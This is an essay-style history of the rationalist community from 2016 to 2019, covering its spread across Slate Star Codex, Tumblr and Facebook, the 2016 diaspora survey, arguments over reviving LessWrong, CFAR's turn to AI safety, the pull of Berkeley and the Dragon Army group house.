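# The rationalist community from 2016 to 2019: dispersal online, concentration in Berkeley and the relaunch of LessWrong

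## Where rationalists gathered online after leaving LessWrong

The rationalist community is a loose group of people who came together around LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason better, and related blogs. In 2016 Scott Alexander, the community's most widely read blogger, defined it by personal ties rather than shared beliefs. In a passage that now appears on LessWrong's page about the community, he described people who met through reading the site and tend to befriend, work with and date one another. Many of them also worry about the risks of advanced AI.

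LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in November 2006. Yudkowsky founded it in early 2009, according to the EA Forum's short history of the site, and used his essays from the older blog as its first content. He arranged them into linked series, known as the Sequences, and members expected one another to have read them.

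Two nonprofits in Berkeley, California, were involved in much of this history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches how to make advanced AI safe, was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, was formed over 2011 and 2012, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Many rationalists also belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

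According to the EA Forum's history, activity on LessWrong had fallen by 2015 to a fraction of what it had been. People disagreed about why, but one reason was clearly that the best-known writers had left. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* lists Alexander, Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser among those who started their own blogs, and the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* says they wanted to write without worrying about whether a subject suited the forum. Rationalists called the result the diaspora. In a Tumblr post that appears in *LessWrong 2.0*, an essay on the forum's future, Alexander wrote that the community was by then "diaspora all the way down" and that the people still on the site were newcomers haunting an abandoned house.

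### The 2016 survey

The best evidence of where rationalists went is the community's 2016 survey. Alexander had run the survey in earlier years, but a user with the pseudonym ingres took it over that year, named it the LessWrong Diaspora Survey and kept it open from 24 March to 1 May. In *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), ingres reported 3,083 respondents. Their mean age was 28, about 84% were male, a little over half lived in the United States, and three in ten had practical computing jobs.

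One question listed communities and asked which ones the respondent was active in. People could tick several.

| Venue | Active respondents | Share of all responses | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex (Alexander's blog) | 832 | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 11.5% | 18.1% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 11.4% | 17.9% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 7.0% | 11.0% |
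| Private rationalist groups | 192 | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| LessWrong Facebook group | 171 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Rationalist Facebook | 150 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Rationalist Twitter | 59 | 1.9% | 3.0% |

The percentages ingres published, shown in the third column, are too low for every venue. ingres divided each count by 3,070, the number of respondents left after filtering out 13, but only 1,950 people answered yes or no for each venue. The other 1,120 skipped the question or quit the survey before reaching it, and dividing by 3,070 counts them as noes. LessWrong's 353 active respondents are 11.5% of the 3,070 but 18.1% of those who answered. The ranking is the same either way, and Slate Star Codex had more active respondents than LessWrong and Tumblr combined.

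Few respondents commented on LessWrong itself. Of the 2,030 who said how often they commented there, 1,718 (84.6%) had not done so in the past year, and 24 commented more than once a week. The 312 who had commented were fewer than the 353 who called themselves active. Most respondents (73%) had never been to a LessWrong meetup.

### Slate Star Codex and the culture war thread

Alexander started Slate Star Codex in February 2013. His long essays on psychiatry, statistics, politics and many other subjects drew a large audience and lively comments. He chose the topics for discussion except in open threads, and readers who wanted to publish their own essays had to do so elsewhere.

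Alexander's own reader survey shows how few of his readers commented regularly. About 5,500 people responded in January 2017, according to *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017). Of the 5,335 with usable data, 54 commented once a week and 45 commented many times a week, together fewer than one in fifty. Readers liked the comments, or at least did not mind them. They rated the comment section 3.5 out of 5 on average, and four in five said that no political bias in it bothered them.

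A reader had also set up a discussion board for the blog on Reddit, r/slatestarcodex, in February 2014. When arguments about race, gender and Donald Trump began to crowd out everything else, the moderators confined them to a single weekly "culture war" thread. Alexander recalls in *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019) that this kept the arguments off the rest of the board, as the moderators had hoped, but that the thread became very popular. It drew thousands of comments a week, some from people who had never heard of the blog, and became a community with its own norms. Regulars told him they knew of no other place where people with opposed politics argued so civilly.

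Outsiders, and some rationalists, described the Culture War thread on the Slate Star Codex subreddit as a haven for the far right. Alexander answered with survey data showing that participants split 51% to 49% between left and right of centre, and that only about 14% were even somewhat favourable to Trump. About 7% identified as alt-right, 13% were against homosexuality, and one person identified as a neo-Nazi. He also classified ten random comments and found four neutral, three liberal and three conservative.

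This shows less than he suggests. Ten comments is a tiny sample, and a headcount of participants treats someone who posted once the same as someone who posted daily. In his 2017 data from the blog itself, people who never commented scored 4.5 on a ten-point scale (higher is more conservative), while people who commented many times a week scored 6.3. That last group had only 45 members, and the blog was a different venue from the thread. Still, if the pattern held on Reddit, a thread with evenly divided participants could well have seemed right-wing. The data do refute the stronger charge that only right-wing people took part in the thread.

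People blamed Alexander for the thread, the rationalists' busiest venue, although he had not created the board and seldom read the thread. He reports that people posted his real name on Twitter, wrote to his friends urging them to drop him, and in one case telephoned the clinic where he worked to try to get him fired. He adds that his own opinions provoked some of this. He had what he calls a nervous breakdown. Around October 2018 he asked the moderators to move the thread to a forum with no connection to his blog, and nine moderators and other stakeholders voted 5 to 4 to do so. On 22 February 2019 he announced that the thread had closed a few weeks before. By then several moderators had opened a successor, r/TheMotte, where the top post gathered 4,243 comments within a week.

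### Tumblr, Facebook and private groups

Tumblr, a network of short blogs whose users repost and answer one another, had almost as many active respondents as LessWrong. It was easy for newcomers to take part. Someone could write three emotional lines about a bad week and get a sympathetic answer, which was unusual on LessWrong, where people corrected each other's statistics. But it was hard to follow an argument across dozens of reposts, or to find it again a month later. Parts of the record could also disappear when users deleted their accounts. A well-known Tumblr critic of MIRI and Yudkowsky, su3su2u1, did so soon after admitting in February 2016 to having used other pseudonyms and lied about personal details.

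Facebook mattered more than its 150 active respondents suggest, because Yudkowsky wrote there. It appealed to him in large part because he could control the discussion. He could block a tiresome commenter at once, and a participant in *Meta-tations on Moderation*, a 2018 LessWrong discussion, cited his Facebook page as a place where he deleted comments that annoyed him. In another LessWrong discussion, *Facebook the rodents and the common knowledge machine*, one user thought the small text box and cluttered page led readers to expect something casual, which helped this user write things there that would otherwise have gone unwritten.

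Said Achmiz, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, was baffled that Yudkowsky chose to post on Facebook when he could keep a proper blog, with archives and its own address, and copy each post to Facebook in full. The reply was that readers would not follow him. People scrolling through Facebook read and comment on the spot, and few click through to a blog, so the discussion of a rationalist's blog post often took place under the Facebook link while the blog's own comments stayed empty. Copying the full text to Facebook lets people read a post without clicking through, but it doesn't bring the comments back to the blog.

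Almost everyone in that discussion agreed that Facebook had faults. Old threads were hard to find, long posts looked bad, and the search page for events listed them in no useful order. Participants disagreed about why people stayed. Some thought Facebook was good enough, since people quickly abandon a tool when something much better appears. Others thought rationalists were stuck, each staying because the others did. Members had built a tool that let people agree to leave Facebook if enough others left at the same time, but it had not worked. The tool should have worked if people were only waiting for each other, so its failure suggests that they also had nowhere good enough to go. It could equally mean that too few people bothered to sign up.

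The quality of what people wrote on Facebook is harder to judge. One participant in *Meta-tations on Moderation* had read rationalists' threads there for years and said their rigour was so low that a few threads had reduced his respect for prominent members. He gave no examples, out of politeness. Even less is known about the private groups, because outsiders could not read them. ingres regretted not asking the 192 people who reported being active in them for details.

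### What respondents wanted from a successor

The survey also asked what a successor to LessWrong should have more or less of. Respondents most often wanted more testing of ideas against data (78%) and more attention to outside sources (71%). Smaller majorities wanted more real-world action (54%) and more focus on self-improvement (51%).

A majority (56%) wanted a successor site to have as much about AI as before, while 31% wanted less and 13% wanted more. In his summary, ingres wrote that people wanted a site with less about AI, but that was true only of most of those who wanted a change.

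Asked whether they would come back to LessWrong, 668 of 1,646 respondents said that they had never left, 557 said yes, 205 said yes under certain conditions and 216 said no. Excluding those who had never left, 78% were at least open to returning. ingres interpreted the conditions that people wrote in as a single requirement that there be something worth reading.

The figure of 668 is hard to explain, since only 353 people had called themselves active on the site. ingres guessed that many had taken the question to be about leaving the community, and checked this by adding everyone active in LessWrong meetups. That brought the total to 493, which still left about a quarter of the 668 unexplained. Some of them were presumably silent readers. Two thirds of respondents had never posted anything on LessWrong, and for them "rejoining" would have meant only reading the site again, so a yes committed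 them to very little.

### Whether the community had moved or shrunk

When ingres published the first results, he noted that turnout had doubled since the previous survey, which he took as consistent with the community having migrated rather than declined. A commenter on *HOWTO*, his later account of how the 2017 survey went wrong, collected the turnout figures for every year.

| Results published | Responses |
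|---|---|
| May 2009 | 166 |
| December 2011 | 1,090 |
| December 2012 | 1,195 |
| January 2014 | 1,636 |
| January 2015 | 1,503 |
| May 2016 | 3,083 (over 1,600 complete) |
| Autumn 2017 | about 300 complete |

The doubling is mostly due to a difference in how responses were counted. Alexander had used Google Forms, which recorded a response only when someone submitted the whole form. ingres used different software, and his 3,083 includes people who stopped partway. *HOWTO* gives his figure for people who finished in 2016 as a little over 1,600, a modest rise from 1,503 and about the same as the turnout reported in January 2014.

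The make-up of the sample had also changed. About 35% of respondents to the previous survey had never registered a LessWrong account, compared with 54% in 2016. The earlier survey had at most about 975 account holders and the later one had 938, so all of the growth on this question came from people without accounts. People leaving LessWrong do not fully explain that pattern. Some of those without accounts may have been longtime silent readers, but others had probably come to the community through Slate Star Codex or Tumblr and had never been active on LessWrong.

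The sample also depended on who heard about the 2016 survey, since respondents chose themselves. The word "diaspora" in the title led Alexander, the blogger Ozy Frantz and others to advertise it to their readers, in some cases without ingres asking. Ingres dropped the word the next year because *2017 LessWrong Survey* (2017) was to focus on plans for a rebuilt site. Alexander did not link to the 2017 survey. Many visitors saw a false warning that their answers could not be saved, and people complained that the single page was too long. About 300 people finished the survey.

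Survey turnout depended on publicity and working software, so neither its rise in 2016 nor its collapse in 2017 is a good measure of the community's size. Alexander's blog drew 5,500 responses to its own survey in January 2017, and nobody supposes that four fifths of the community disappeared in eighteen months. The evidence for a move is how the 2016 respondents were spread across venues, which does not depend on how many people took part, although it does depend on which blogs linked to the survey. When ingres asked people why they had ignored the 2017 survey, some in a Slate Star Codex chatroom said it was not meant for them because they had no connection with LessWrong, even though they had read the Sequences.

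## Whether to revive LessWrong or close it

In December 2015 Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver, asked LessWrong's remaining users whether to repair the site or close it. His essay *LessWrong 2.0* leaned heavily towards closing it. By September 2017 he led the site, and a team he supported was launching its replacement.

### Vaniver's case for an archive

Vaniver thought LessWrong had faded partly because it had worked. He compared it to a booster rocket, which lifts its payload and then drops away. MIRI now had steady funding and all the publicity it wanted, so Yudkowsky could do research instead of writing to win supporters. Vaniver also saw failures. By about 2012 people had said most of what they had to say about rationality, nobody was sure which subjects belonged on the site, and people working on the causes that benefited from LessWrong wrote little for it.

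He found that the site still had three roles. It was a central place to learn what others in the community were writing and doing, it gave newcomers things to read and people to talk to, and it advertised meetups. When he checked its meetup map from Austin, Texas, one of the five nearest meetups was in Brussels. He thought other tools would fill each role better: Reddit or an edited online magazine for gathering links, something like Wikipedia for teaching, and a separate directory for meetups.

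If the site were left as it was, old links would keep bringing newcomers to a mostly deserted forum, and they would judge rationalists by whoever was still posting there. So he wanted either to make LessWrong work in all three roles or to stop new posts and comments, keep the old ones as an archive and tell visitors where everyone had gone.

Yet he already had much of what a revival would need. MIRI and Trike Apps, the company that maintained the site, were willing to make changes and pay for them. He had written to many prominent former contributors, and everyone who replied was interested in coming back if the others returned at the same time. A reader who had found Paris meetups through the site liked having everything in one place and probably wouldn't bother with several sites.

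The site stayed open through 2016. By November Vaniver was one of its few moderators and had technical control of it, though he often deferred to people who spent little time there. Users could post links to outside blogs. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, lists 50 posts from that month, 22 of which link to other sites. Vaniver's post that month, a short one about Main, the section for polished essays, drew eight comments.

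### Salamon's case for a single conversation

The post that changed the discussion came on 27 November 2016 and drew 365 comments. In *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016), Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, began a long way from forums:

1. The world is in deadly danger, and surviving will take something like a miracle of good thinking.
2. Rationalists and effective altruists have a real chance of helping.
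3. To help, they must think together cumulatively about AI safety, about the world in which the problem arises and about how to think well.
4. They can do this better in a single conversation, where people share terms, build on arguments they have accepted in common, and either answer objections or take them into account.
5. A single conversation works much better if there is a set of posts that everyone can be assumed to have read. LessWrong used to provide one, and no other site had replaced it.

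She concluded that it was worth trying to make LessWrong that place again.

Salamon assumes the danger but argues that the community can help. Her main evidence is that AI risk had become a fairly respectable subject, which she credits largely to Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others who were in these circles around 2008. She supports the need for cumulative thinking by arguing that small groups have often made the progress in history, and that even if the relevant facts are already known, some small group still has to combine them and apply them to AI. She describes the benefits of a single conversation but doesn't demonstrate them, and she gives no example of an idea that the community lost because its writers had scattered. She warns readers that she used to think differently and can't fully explain what changed her mind.

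The urgency of her argument comes from AI safety. Her claims about conversation would apply equally to people studying other subjects, and a reader unworried about AI could accept them but would have less reason to give up a comfortable blog. The track record she cites also does not clearly support a revival, since Vaniver had taken much the same success as a sign that LessWrong had done its job. A small circle can share its reading by email or across an office, so her point about small groups is not by itself a reason to have a public forum.

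Salamon's argument about incentives is stronger. Most of the value of a shared conversation goes to people other than the writer, so self-interested writers will stay on their own sites even if everyone would be better off sharing one. She asked them to treat posting on LessWrong as a civic duty. She had considered Arbital, a new site, and the Effective Altruism Forum, but preferred LessWrong because people felt free to discuss anything there and the Sequences were easy to link to.

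About three hours before Salamon posted, the blogger Sarah Constantin published *A Return to Discussion*, about what writers had to fear. She wrote that a blog makes its owner accountable because it belongs to the writer and its archives are public and searchable, so anyone can find the mistakes. That exposes the writer to serious critics as well as trolls. People can protect themselves by announcing in advance that their writing is no good, but Constantin wanted them to go back to making arguments for which others could hold them to account.

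One blogger who replied wanted that accountability but refused to move everything to LessWrong. In the blogger's view, criticism helps when a writer is explaining a worked-out idea, but when the idea is half-formed, a literal-minded critic attacks the wording and distracts from what the writer was trying to point at. Another commenter thought fear mattered less than convenience, because people move to whatever medium takes the least effort. If that is right, an appeal to civic duty has to overcome a small inconvenience every time someone posts, and it will probably wear off.

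### Aggregators, Arbital and the missing authors

A user called Alexandros told Salamon that LessWrong had been the wrong kind of site from the beginning. He argued that strong writers like their independence, but had to post on LessWrong if they wanted a discussion there. He believed the site had lost Robin Hanson on its first day for this reason, and that its rule against politics had helped to drive Alexander away. He wanted to archive LessWrong and replace it with a page like Hacker News, where users submit links, vote on them and discuss them. Writers could then keep their own blogs while readers found their posts in one place.

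A link aggregator would have suited small bloggers. Another commenter pointed out that when a blogger copies a post to a bigger site, Google may rank the copy higher and treat the original as spam, whereas a link sends readers to the blog itself. Rationalists had already tried something similar with r/RationalistDiaspora, a Reddit board meant to collect links from across the community, but by the time of Vaniver's essay its founder seemed to be the only person submitting any. A user who had hoped it would work thought too few people had ever seen it. An aggregator needs an audience to be useful, and LessWrong still had some of its old one.

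Alexandros insisted that any plan would fail without clear ownership and a committed leader. He could not tell who owned LessWrong or who could approve changes. He asked for a "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title that programmers give to the person who makes the final decisions on a project. Salamon nominated Vaniver, with authority over the site's norms, features and fundraising, and several people seconded the nomination. Vaniver held back so that others could suggest alternatives. One supporter worried that people were choosing him only because they knew his name, and another commenter noted that a vote could not guarantee that the dictator would be benevolent. Nor could a vote in a comment thread transfer control of the site, which required the agreement of MIRI and Trike Apps. By September 2017 the community had declared Vaniver leader "somewhat unanimously", in the words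 of Oliver Habryka, who was building the new site.

Other people were waiting for Arbital. It had three full-time programmers and a working wiki for explanations, and it was adding discussion. Its team planned to let users mark the main claims in a post, attach probabilities to them and turn settled points into pages for newcomers. At first, people would need an invitation to join the discussions. The announcement cited Salamon and Constantin, but the team wrote that replacing LessWrong was "not an explicit goal". If the community decided to move, the team would probably help import the archives.

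Alexandros thought hints of this kind did harm, because vague promises of a better site divided people's effort and kept things as they were. He was right about at least one person, Habryka, who put off working on LessWrong for several months because he vaguely expected Arbital to solve the site's problems. Arbital had never really promised to, and Arbital's own plan did not work out.

*LessWrong Is Not about Forum Software, LessWrong Is about Posts*, from July 2017, proposed a much simpler plan of bringing back Yudkowsky, then Alexander, and keeping Gwern Branwen, a prolific independent researcher who had never left. The writer estimated that Yudkowsky and Alexander together accounted for about 80% of what had been good about the site, and expected nearly everyone else to follow them. The writer added that anyone who would rather let LessWrong die should close it properly, with a final thread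 directing people to the Slate Star Codex subreddit.

The writer admitted to having done no research, and commenters pointed out problems with the plan to bring back Alexander and Yudkowsky. Both already had livelier audiences elsewhere, and anyone with a blog could reach LessWrong's readers by posting a link. Someone working on the revival replied that software mattered too, since easier moderation was part of what kept Yudkowsky on Facebook. The plan also did nothing about the loss of promising newer writers. The same person noted that organisations had hired many of them, and they presumably then had less time to post.

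### The attempt to come back by posting

Salamon's appeal brought people back for a while. She promised to post and comment more often, and reported that Constantin, Ben Hoffman, Valentine Smith and others planned to do the same. Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong user who later worked on the new site, wrote in *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1* (19 January 2017) that old members had been very active for a week or two. Good posts had continued to appear since then, but he found them less inspiring, and the comments were weak enough to discourage him.

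Arnold liked being able to see so many of the community's posts in one place, but he disliked links that took him to other sites. He wondered whether LessWrong should publish the important ideas and leave the discussion to more casual places such as Facebook. Salamon wanted people to read the same posts and reply to them in the same place, and this would have achieved only the first. Arnold also complained that effective altruists rarely came across the ideas on LessWrong, which he thought they could use.

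His account is one participant's impression after a month, but the comments beneath it describe some of the site's problems. For years one user had run fake accounts to vote down people he disagreed with. Moderators could ban an account, but they could not undo its votes or easily find accounts that voted without commenting. Shortly before Arnold wrote, the site had switched off downvotes as a stopgap. Vaniver thought this might have reduced the revival's momentum. Others missed being able to downvote bad comments, although Arnold replied that things had not been particularly good a month earlier, when downvotes still worked.

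Gordon Worley, another user, hesitated to share LessWrong articles with outsiders because the site was not respectable, a problem that better voting would not fix. He did not think it had been any more respectable two years earlier. He preferred to write for a wider public elsewhere.

In the same discussion, Vaniver announced a new organisation with LessWrong as its main project. He also announced a move to new code because the old code was not worth repairing. His optimistic estimate was that the team would be ready to move the database in about two weeks. The open beta began eight months later.

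### Alexander's doubts and Habryka's answer

Alexander did not expect any of this to work. In a 2017 Reddit comment, he argued that the site had declined because other writers lacked Yudkowsky's unusual talents. Yudkowsky wrote about decision theory, metaphysics and self-help as parts of one philosophy, and readers interested in one subject would follow him into the others. When other people wrote about the same subjects, the site became a random collection of topics. Yudkowsky could also be strange without seeming like a crackpot. Most of his imitators were dull or cranks, and the subjects attracted cranks anyway, so people became embarrassed to be seen on the site.

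Alexander thought the audience made this worse. Engineers with physics doctorates shared the site with clever, lonely fourteen-year-olds who had decided that this was their tribe, and not much appealed to both groups. The moderators enforced the rule against politics badly and could not stop the fake accounts. Hardly anyone felt sure enough to post in Main, so nearly everything went into a section intended for casual posts. Eventually the best writers stayed away while newcomers kept arriving, which gave the best writers another reason to stay away. Alexander thought the revival projects would fail because they were trying to break this cycle while ignoring most of its causes.

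Habryka published his answer on 15 September 2017, in his plan for the new site. He thought people should ask why LessWrong would ever have succeeded, since any online platform declines if nobody has the job of fixing it. In his view, most of its problems could have been fixed years earlier, but nobody had the motivation, mandate and resources to do it. Adding link posts to the old site had taken three weeks of getting permissions and hiring a contractor who first had to understand the code, whereas he could build them on the new site in an afternoon.

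He accepted much of what Alexander said about bad writing but thought any community that took in newcomers would produce it. He compared new members to undergraduates, who have naive ideas about their field and learn when someone explains what is wrong with those ideas. Frequent commenters he interviewed had usually needed three to six months before they felt comfortable commenting often, and six to eight before they posted often. He wanted moderators and trusted users to promote the best posts, so that newcomers could write without everyone having to read the results. He also thought Alexander underrated the other writers, and listed Salamon, Constantin, Hoffman, Luke Muehlhauser, the researcher Carl Shulman and Alexander himself as people who could write about Yudkowsky's subjects without sounding like cranks.

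This answers the complaint about noise better than the complaint about Yudkowsky, because hiding bad essays through promotion cannot make the work of six good writers with different interests feel like one philosophy. Several people on the list already had their own blogs, so Habryka had shown that the writers existed but not that they would write for LessWrong.

### What the disagreement turned on

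Salamon thought ideas would not build on one another properly without a shared forum. Her opponents thought the important work had moved into organisations. One commenter argued that people who cared about AI risk had started MIRI and people who cared about habits of mind had started CFAR, so a forum should hope to lose its best members. Another preferred a network of independent bloggers, thinking it less likely to become an echo chamber, but conceded that nobody could find them without some central place. People also disagreed about whether shared reading had settled much in the past. A defender of the old site said that telling newcomers to read the Sequences had saved endless arguments about basics. A critic replied that newcomers who read them often found their own objection in the comments, unanswered. That is a problem for Salamon's hope, because readers cannot safely build on a post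 if nobody has dealt with the objections to it.

The survey figures on whether good writers would return were encouraging but came mostly from readers. The former contributors Vaniver consulted had said they were interested in all returning together, but only some came back in the winter of 2016, so that winter did not test the idea. Other writers had reasons to write elsewhere that coordination would not remove. Jacob Falkovich, who blogged about basketball statistics and Pokémon as well as rationality, doubted that his lighter posts would fit LessWrong's standards. Branwen said in a later comment in *sunwillrise's Shortform* that having his own website, with a programmer to add features on demand, had made him much more interested in writing primarily for it. He said that being able to ban a tiresome LessWrong user from his posts would have made only a slight difference.

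The dispute over causes is harder to settle because bad software and weak leadership are difficult to separate. The code stayed bad while nobody clearly had the authority to replace it. One volunteer spent four to six hours trying to add a page where moderators could see who had voted on a comment, and gave up when he realised he needed another ten to fifteen. Potential contributors also complained that they could not find out whether anyone would accept their changes, or who made that decision.

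The effects of leadership and authorship are also hard to separate, because Yudkowsky had been both the site's founder and its main writer. According to the EA Forum's history, he turned mainly to fan fiction around 2013, about when Alexander started his blog. LessWrong therefore lost much of its leadership and its two best-known authors at around the same time, and its decline fits Habryka's explanation as well as Alexander's. The new site would change the software and the leadership at the same time, so a recovery could not show which had mattered more. A recovery could count against Alexander's view only if it did not depend on Yudkowsky.

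## Whether to gather in Berkeley

Six days after Anna Salamon asked rationalists to return to LessWrong, she announced that CFAR would make AI safety its focus. Concern about AI motivated both. People could join LessWrong from anywhere, but joining the community that had formed around CFAR and MIRI meant living in or near Berkeley. Rationalists disagreed about whether more of them should move there.

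### What drew people there

In October 2016, during its most ambitious fundraiser so far, MIRI (2016) described itself as a Berkeley-based research nonprofit. CFAR had an office on Addison Street, where Alexander arranged a meetup for his readers that April. Both organisations had a large new funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, which makes grants on effective altruist principles. It awarded CFAR $1,035,000 over two years in July and MIRI $500,000 in August, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. It made the MIRI grant despite "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed.

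Sarah Constantin, whose friends lived on her street, wrote in 2017 that the community in Berkeley had set up several shared houses and begun to organise mutual aid and dispute resolution. It also had a serious plan for a *baugruppe*, a building that its future residents commission together, and early plans for a centre where children would direct their own education. She wanted to raise children in Berkeley with far more freedom than most parents allow.

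Raymond Arnold was driving across the country to join them that August. He wrote that he had heard about the drama, but on every visit to the Bay Area he had felt a buzz, a sense that saving the world was a normal thing to attempt. That feeling had changed his life. He also thought people there should be able to work on something that merely made their home nicer without others hinting that they should do something more important.

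In his 2015 essay, Vaniver favoured spending money on bringing rationalists together in person, but was unsure whether the next person should move to the Bay Area or to a smaller hub.

### CFAR's turn to AI safety

CFAR had officially been neutral about causes, teaching people to reason and leaving them to decide how to use the skill. In practice it already leaned towards AI. In the spring of 2016 it was offering free summer programmes, mostly for mathematicians interested in AI risk. In December, Salamon (2016) wrote in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that the organisation needed a simple, clear mission. She compared the change to Luke Muehlhauser's work at MIRI, where he had replaced chaos with an intelligible structure. The people CFAR hoped to serve still included effective altruists choosing careers and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works.

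Some objectors agreed with her about AI but thought that was a reason for CFAR to stay neutral, since it could then reach people whom talk of AI would put off. CFAR replied on 12 December in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016). In the comments, one donor said they expected to stop giving, because neutrality had protected the integrity of methods that were still young. Another reader feared that fewer people would join the community, and someone answered that this was fine if those who did join were more useful for AI safety.

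Another critic worried that CFAR's students would feel pressure to accept the community's view of AI instead of thinking it through. The critic wanted a new organisation to take on the AI work, leaving CFAR to teach reasoning as before.

Salamon struggled to put the new aim into words. In a comment on Stephanie Zolayvar's (2016) page about the change, she suggested "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" and asked for help improving the wording. Existential risk here means threats to humanity's survival. The slogan makes sense if AI safety needs people who can think honestly about a confusing subject, because training them to reach an approved answer would defeat the purpose.

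It does not remove the pressure the critic described. Salamon later told prospective donors that giving to CFAR was among the best ways to relieve the shortage of talent in AI risk work, though she knew no good way to measure this. An organisation that raises money on those terms has a reason to favour students who come to share its concern about AI risk, even if its teachers try not to.

### A good home and a poor workplace

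Eight months later, Constantin (2017) argued in *The Craft is Not The Community* that the Berkeley community was good at looking after its members and bad at most other things it attempted. She took a group's culture to be whatever it rewards and punishes in practice, and thought Berkeley's core value was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". She approved of this and wanted to live among such people. But she argued that a project meant to change something in the outside world has to turn people away for incompetence, which a home cannot do to its residents.

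She therefore wanted to separate the two. Rationalists who had succeeded in business had hired the best people they could find, and their companies were not rationalist projects. She worked in drug development, at a company that needed good biologists and engineers regardless of who their friends were. AI research likewise needed the strongest computer scientists available, and recruiting mainly from one social circle did not help. Doing that research also did not make people better at babysitting or settling quarrels between housemates.

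Constantin did not list the failed projects or compare them with similar projects elsewhere. She had doubted that rationalists reasoned better than other educated people, but had to correct this supporting point with a note that respondents to the 2012 LessWrong survey had done significantly better on questions about cognitive bias than the participants in the original studies. The correction does not damage her main argument, which is about what a workplace and a home each require. The Open Philanthropy Project's reservations about MIRI's research give her some support, although it still thought the work worth half a million dollars.

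One reader, blacktrance, replied that the community was something between a neighbourhood and a chess club, and that its members mostly agreed with the Sequences and shared a set of mental tools. Blacktrance thought their tolerance of odd people came from taking ideas seriously. Constantin answered that this might have been true in about 2012 but no longer was.

That answer alarmed Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist in New York. In *What is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture* (2017), he accepted her description but argued that if Berkeley rationalists no longer cared most about reasoning well and saving the world, they should return to those priorities. He thought sending the serious work elsewhere would take the community further from them. He partly blamed the city, quoting the investor Paul Graham, who had written in 2008 that Berkeley's message was "you should live better" and that the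 city was not humming with ambition.

Mowshowitz also thought Berkeley was ruining rationalist groups in other cities by drawing away their best members. They felt comfortable moving because they believed the other groups existed to supply people to Berkeley. Some people used "the rationalist community" to mean only those living in Berkeley. Those who moved paid what he called stratospheric rents. According to a plan for a group house that year, the average room within five miles of downtown Berkeley cost about $1,100 a month before utilities.

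He had a clearer view of the loss in New York than of Berkeley, and he asked residents whether Constantin was right. He gave no figures for how many people had left and didn't say which groups had suffered. The mechanism is still plausible, because a small meetup may depend on two or three organisers, who are also the people most likely to care enough to move.

Others thought instead that work on AI risk was weakening Berkeley's social life. One participant in a later LessWrong discussion described a group working on existential risk that recruited from among Berkeley's rationalists, with some debilitating effects on everyone else. The same person thought some of this harm was unavoidable because the work badly needed capable people. Another reported complaints that projects approved by effective altruists automatically seemed to deserve more support than any others. Rationalists who arrived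 without a place in this work could feel unwelcome. One suspected that this came from his own feelings of inadequacy, and another participant pointed out that events and circles of friends have limited room.

These complaints are compatible with Mowshowitz's if they concern different people. A city could contain an overworked group devoted to AI and a larger group that had mostly stopped thinking about it, and each could disappoint the other. Constantin recommended a similar arrangement, but she expected it to make both groups happier.

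A more hopeful commenter compared rationalists outside Berkeley to Mormons outside Utah a century ago, arguing that a movement gathers in one place before it grows and that the people left behind are bound to feel neglected for a while. The commenter conceded that anyone who expected dangerous AI soon might think there was no time to wait. The comparison is also biased towards movements that survived, since few people remember those that gathered and then dwindled.

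In November 2017 a long essay, *The Craft & The Community* (2017), collected the many criticisms. According to the essay, most people sensed that something was wrong but disagreed about whether it was more like a vitamin deficiency or a malignant tumour.

### Dragon Army

Dragon Army, a house that Duncan Sabien of CFAR ran for six months from the autumn of 2017, was the clearest test of whether a Berkeley household could also hold its members to high standards. Sabien thought rationalists' group houses were often lonely and accomplished little, and that their members gave up on new habits before seeing the benefits. The charter he posted on LessWrong that year named him commander. Members would spend about 90 hours a month on exercise, shared meals, conversations, chores and projects, and he could decide how they spent about 15 of those hours even if they objected. He argued that someone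 ought to try a strict house because the community had run twenty or thirty relaxed ones and no strict one.

The idea frightened many readers. Alexander noticed that people on LessWrong mostly offered constructive criticism, while people on Tumblr mostly expressed horror. The critics persuaded him that the house was a very bad idea, but he later became less worried. One commenter offered Sabien a reading list on cults, and Sabien promised to read at least 30,000 words of it within two weeks. A more practical objection was that members who had to leave could lose their friends and their home at once and still owe rent until they found a replacement the house would accept.

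Mowshowitz supported the experiment, partly because he found people in the Bay Area so unreliable that only about half his plans with friends there worked out. He gave the house a 20% chance of success, a 30% chance of failing usefully, a 25% chance of petering out and a 25% chance of disaster, mostly through ordinary household quarrels. He warned that members would spend less than a quarter of their time on anything outsiders could judge.

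In his *Dragon Army Retrospective* (2018), Sabien graded the house B− against an ordinary rationalist house and D− against the charter. He gave himself a D. The best period was the first six weeks or so, when everyone got up to exercise together three times a week and missed sessions only because of illness or travel. They then counted the exercise as a success and moved on to other experiments, most of which they soon dropped. Weekly check-ins began only after several months, and nobody checked whether members were putting in the roughly twenty hours a week they had promised. When a member eventually asked whether the house had standards, Sabien said that it did not and that this was his fault.

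He explained the failure with a version of the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Ten hunters each choose to hunt a stag or rabbits, and share whatever they catch.

| What the ten hunters choose | Total cost | Total catch | Net result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hunt the stag | 50 | 100 | +50 |
| All hunt rabbits | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Nine hunt the stag, one hunts rabbits | 46 | 3 | −43 |

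The stag escapes if even one hunter goes after rabbits, so a hunter who doubts the others is safer hunting rabbits too. Sabien had wanted a house where people trusted each other enough to hunt the stag. Instead, some members kept making sacrifices that the others had never agreed to match, and felt betrayed.

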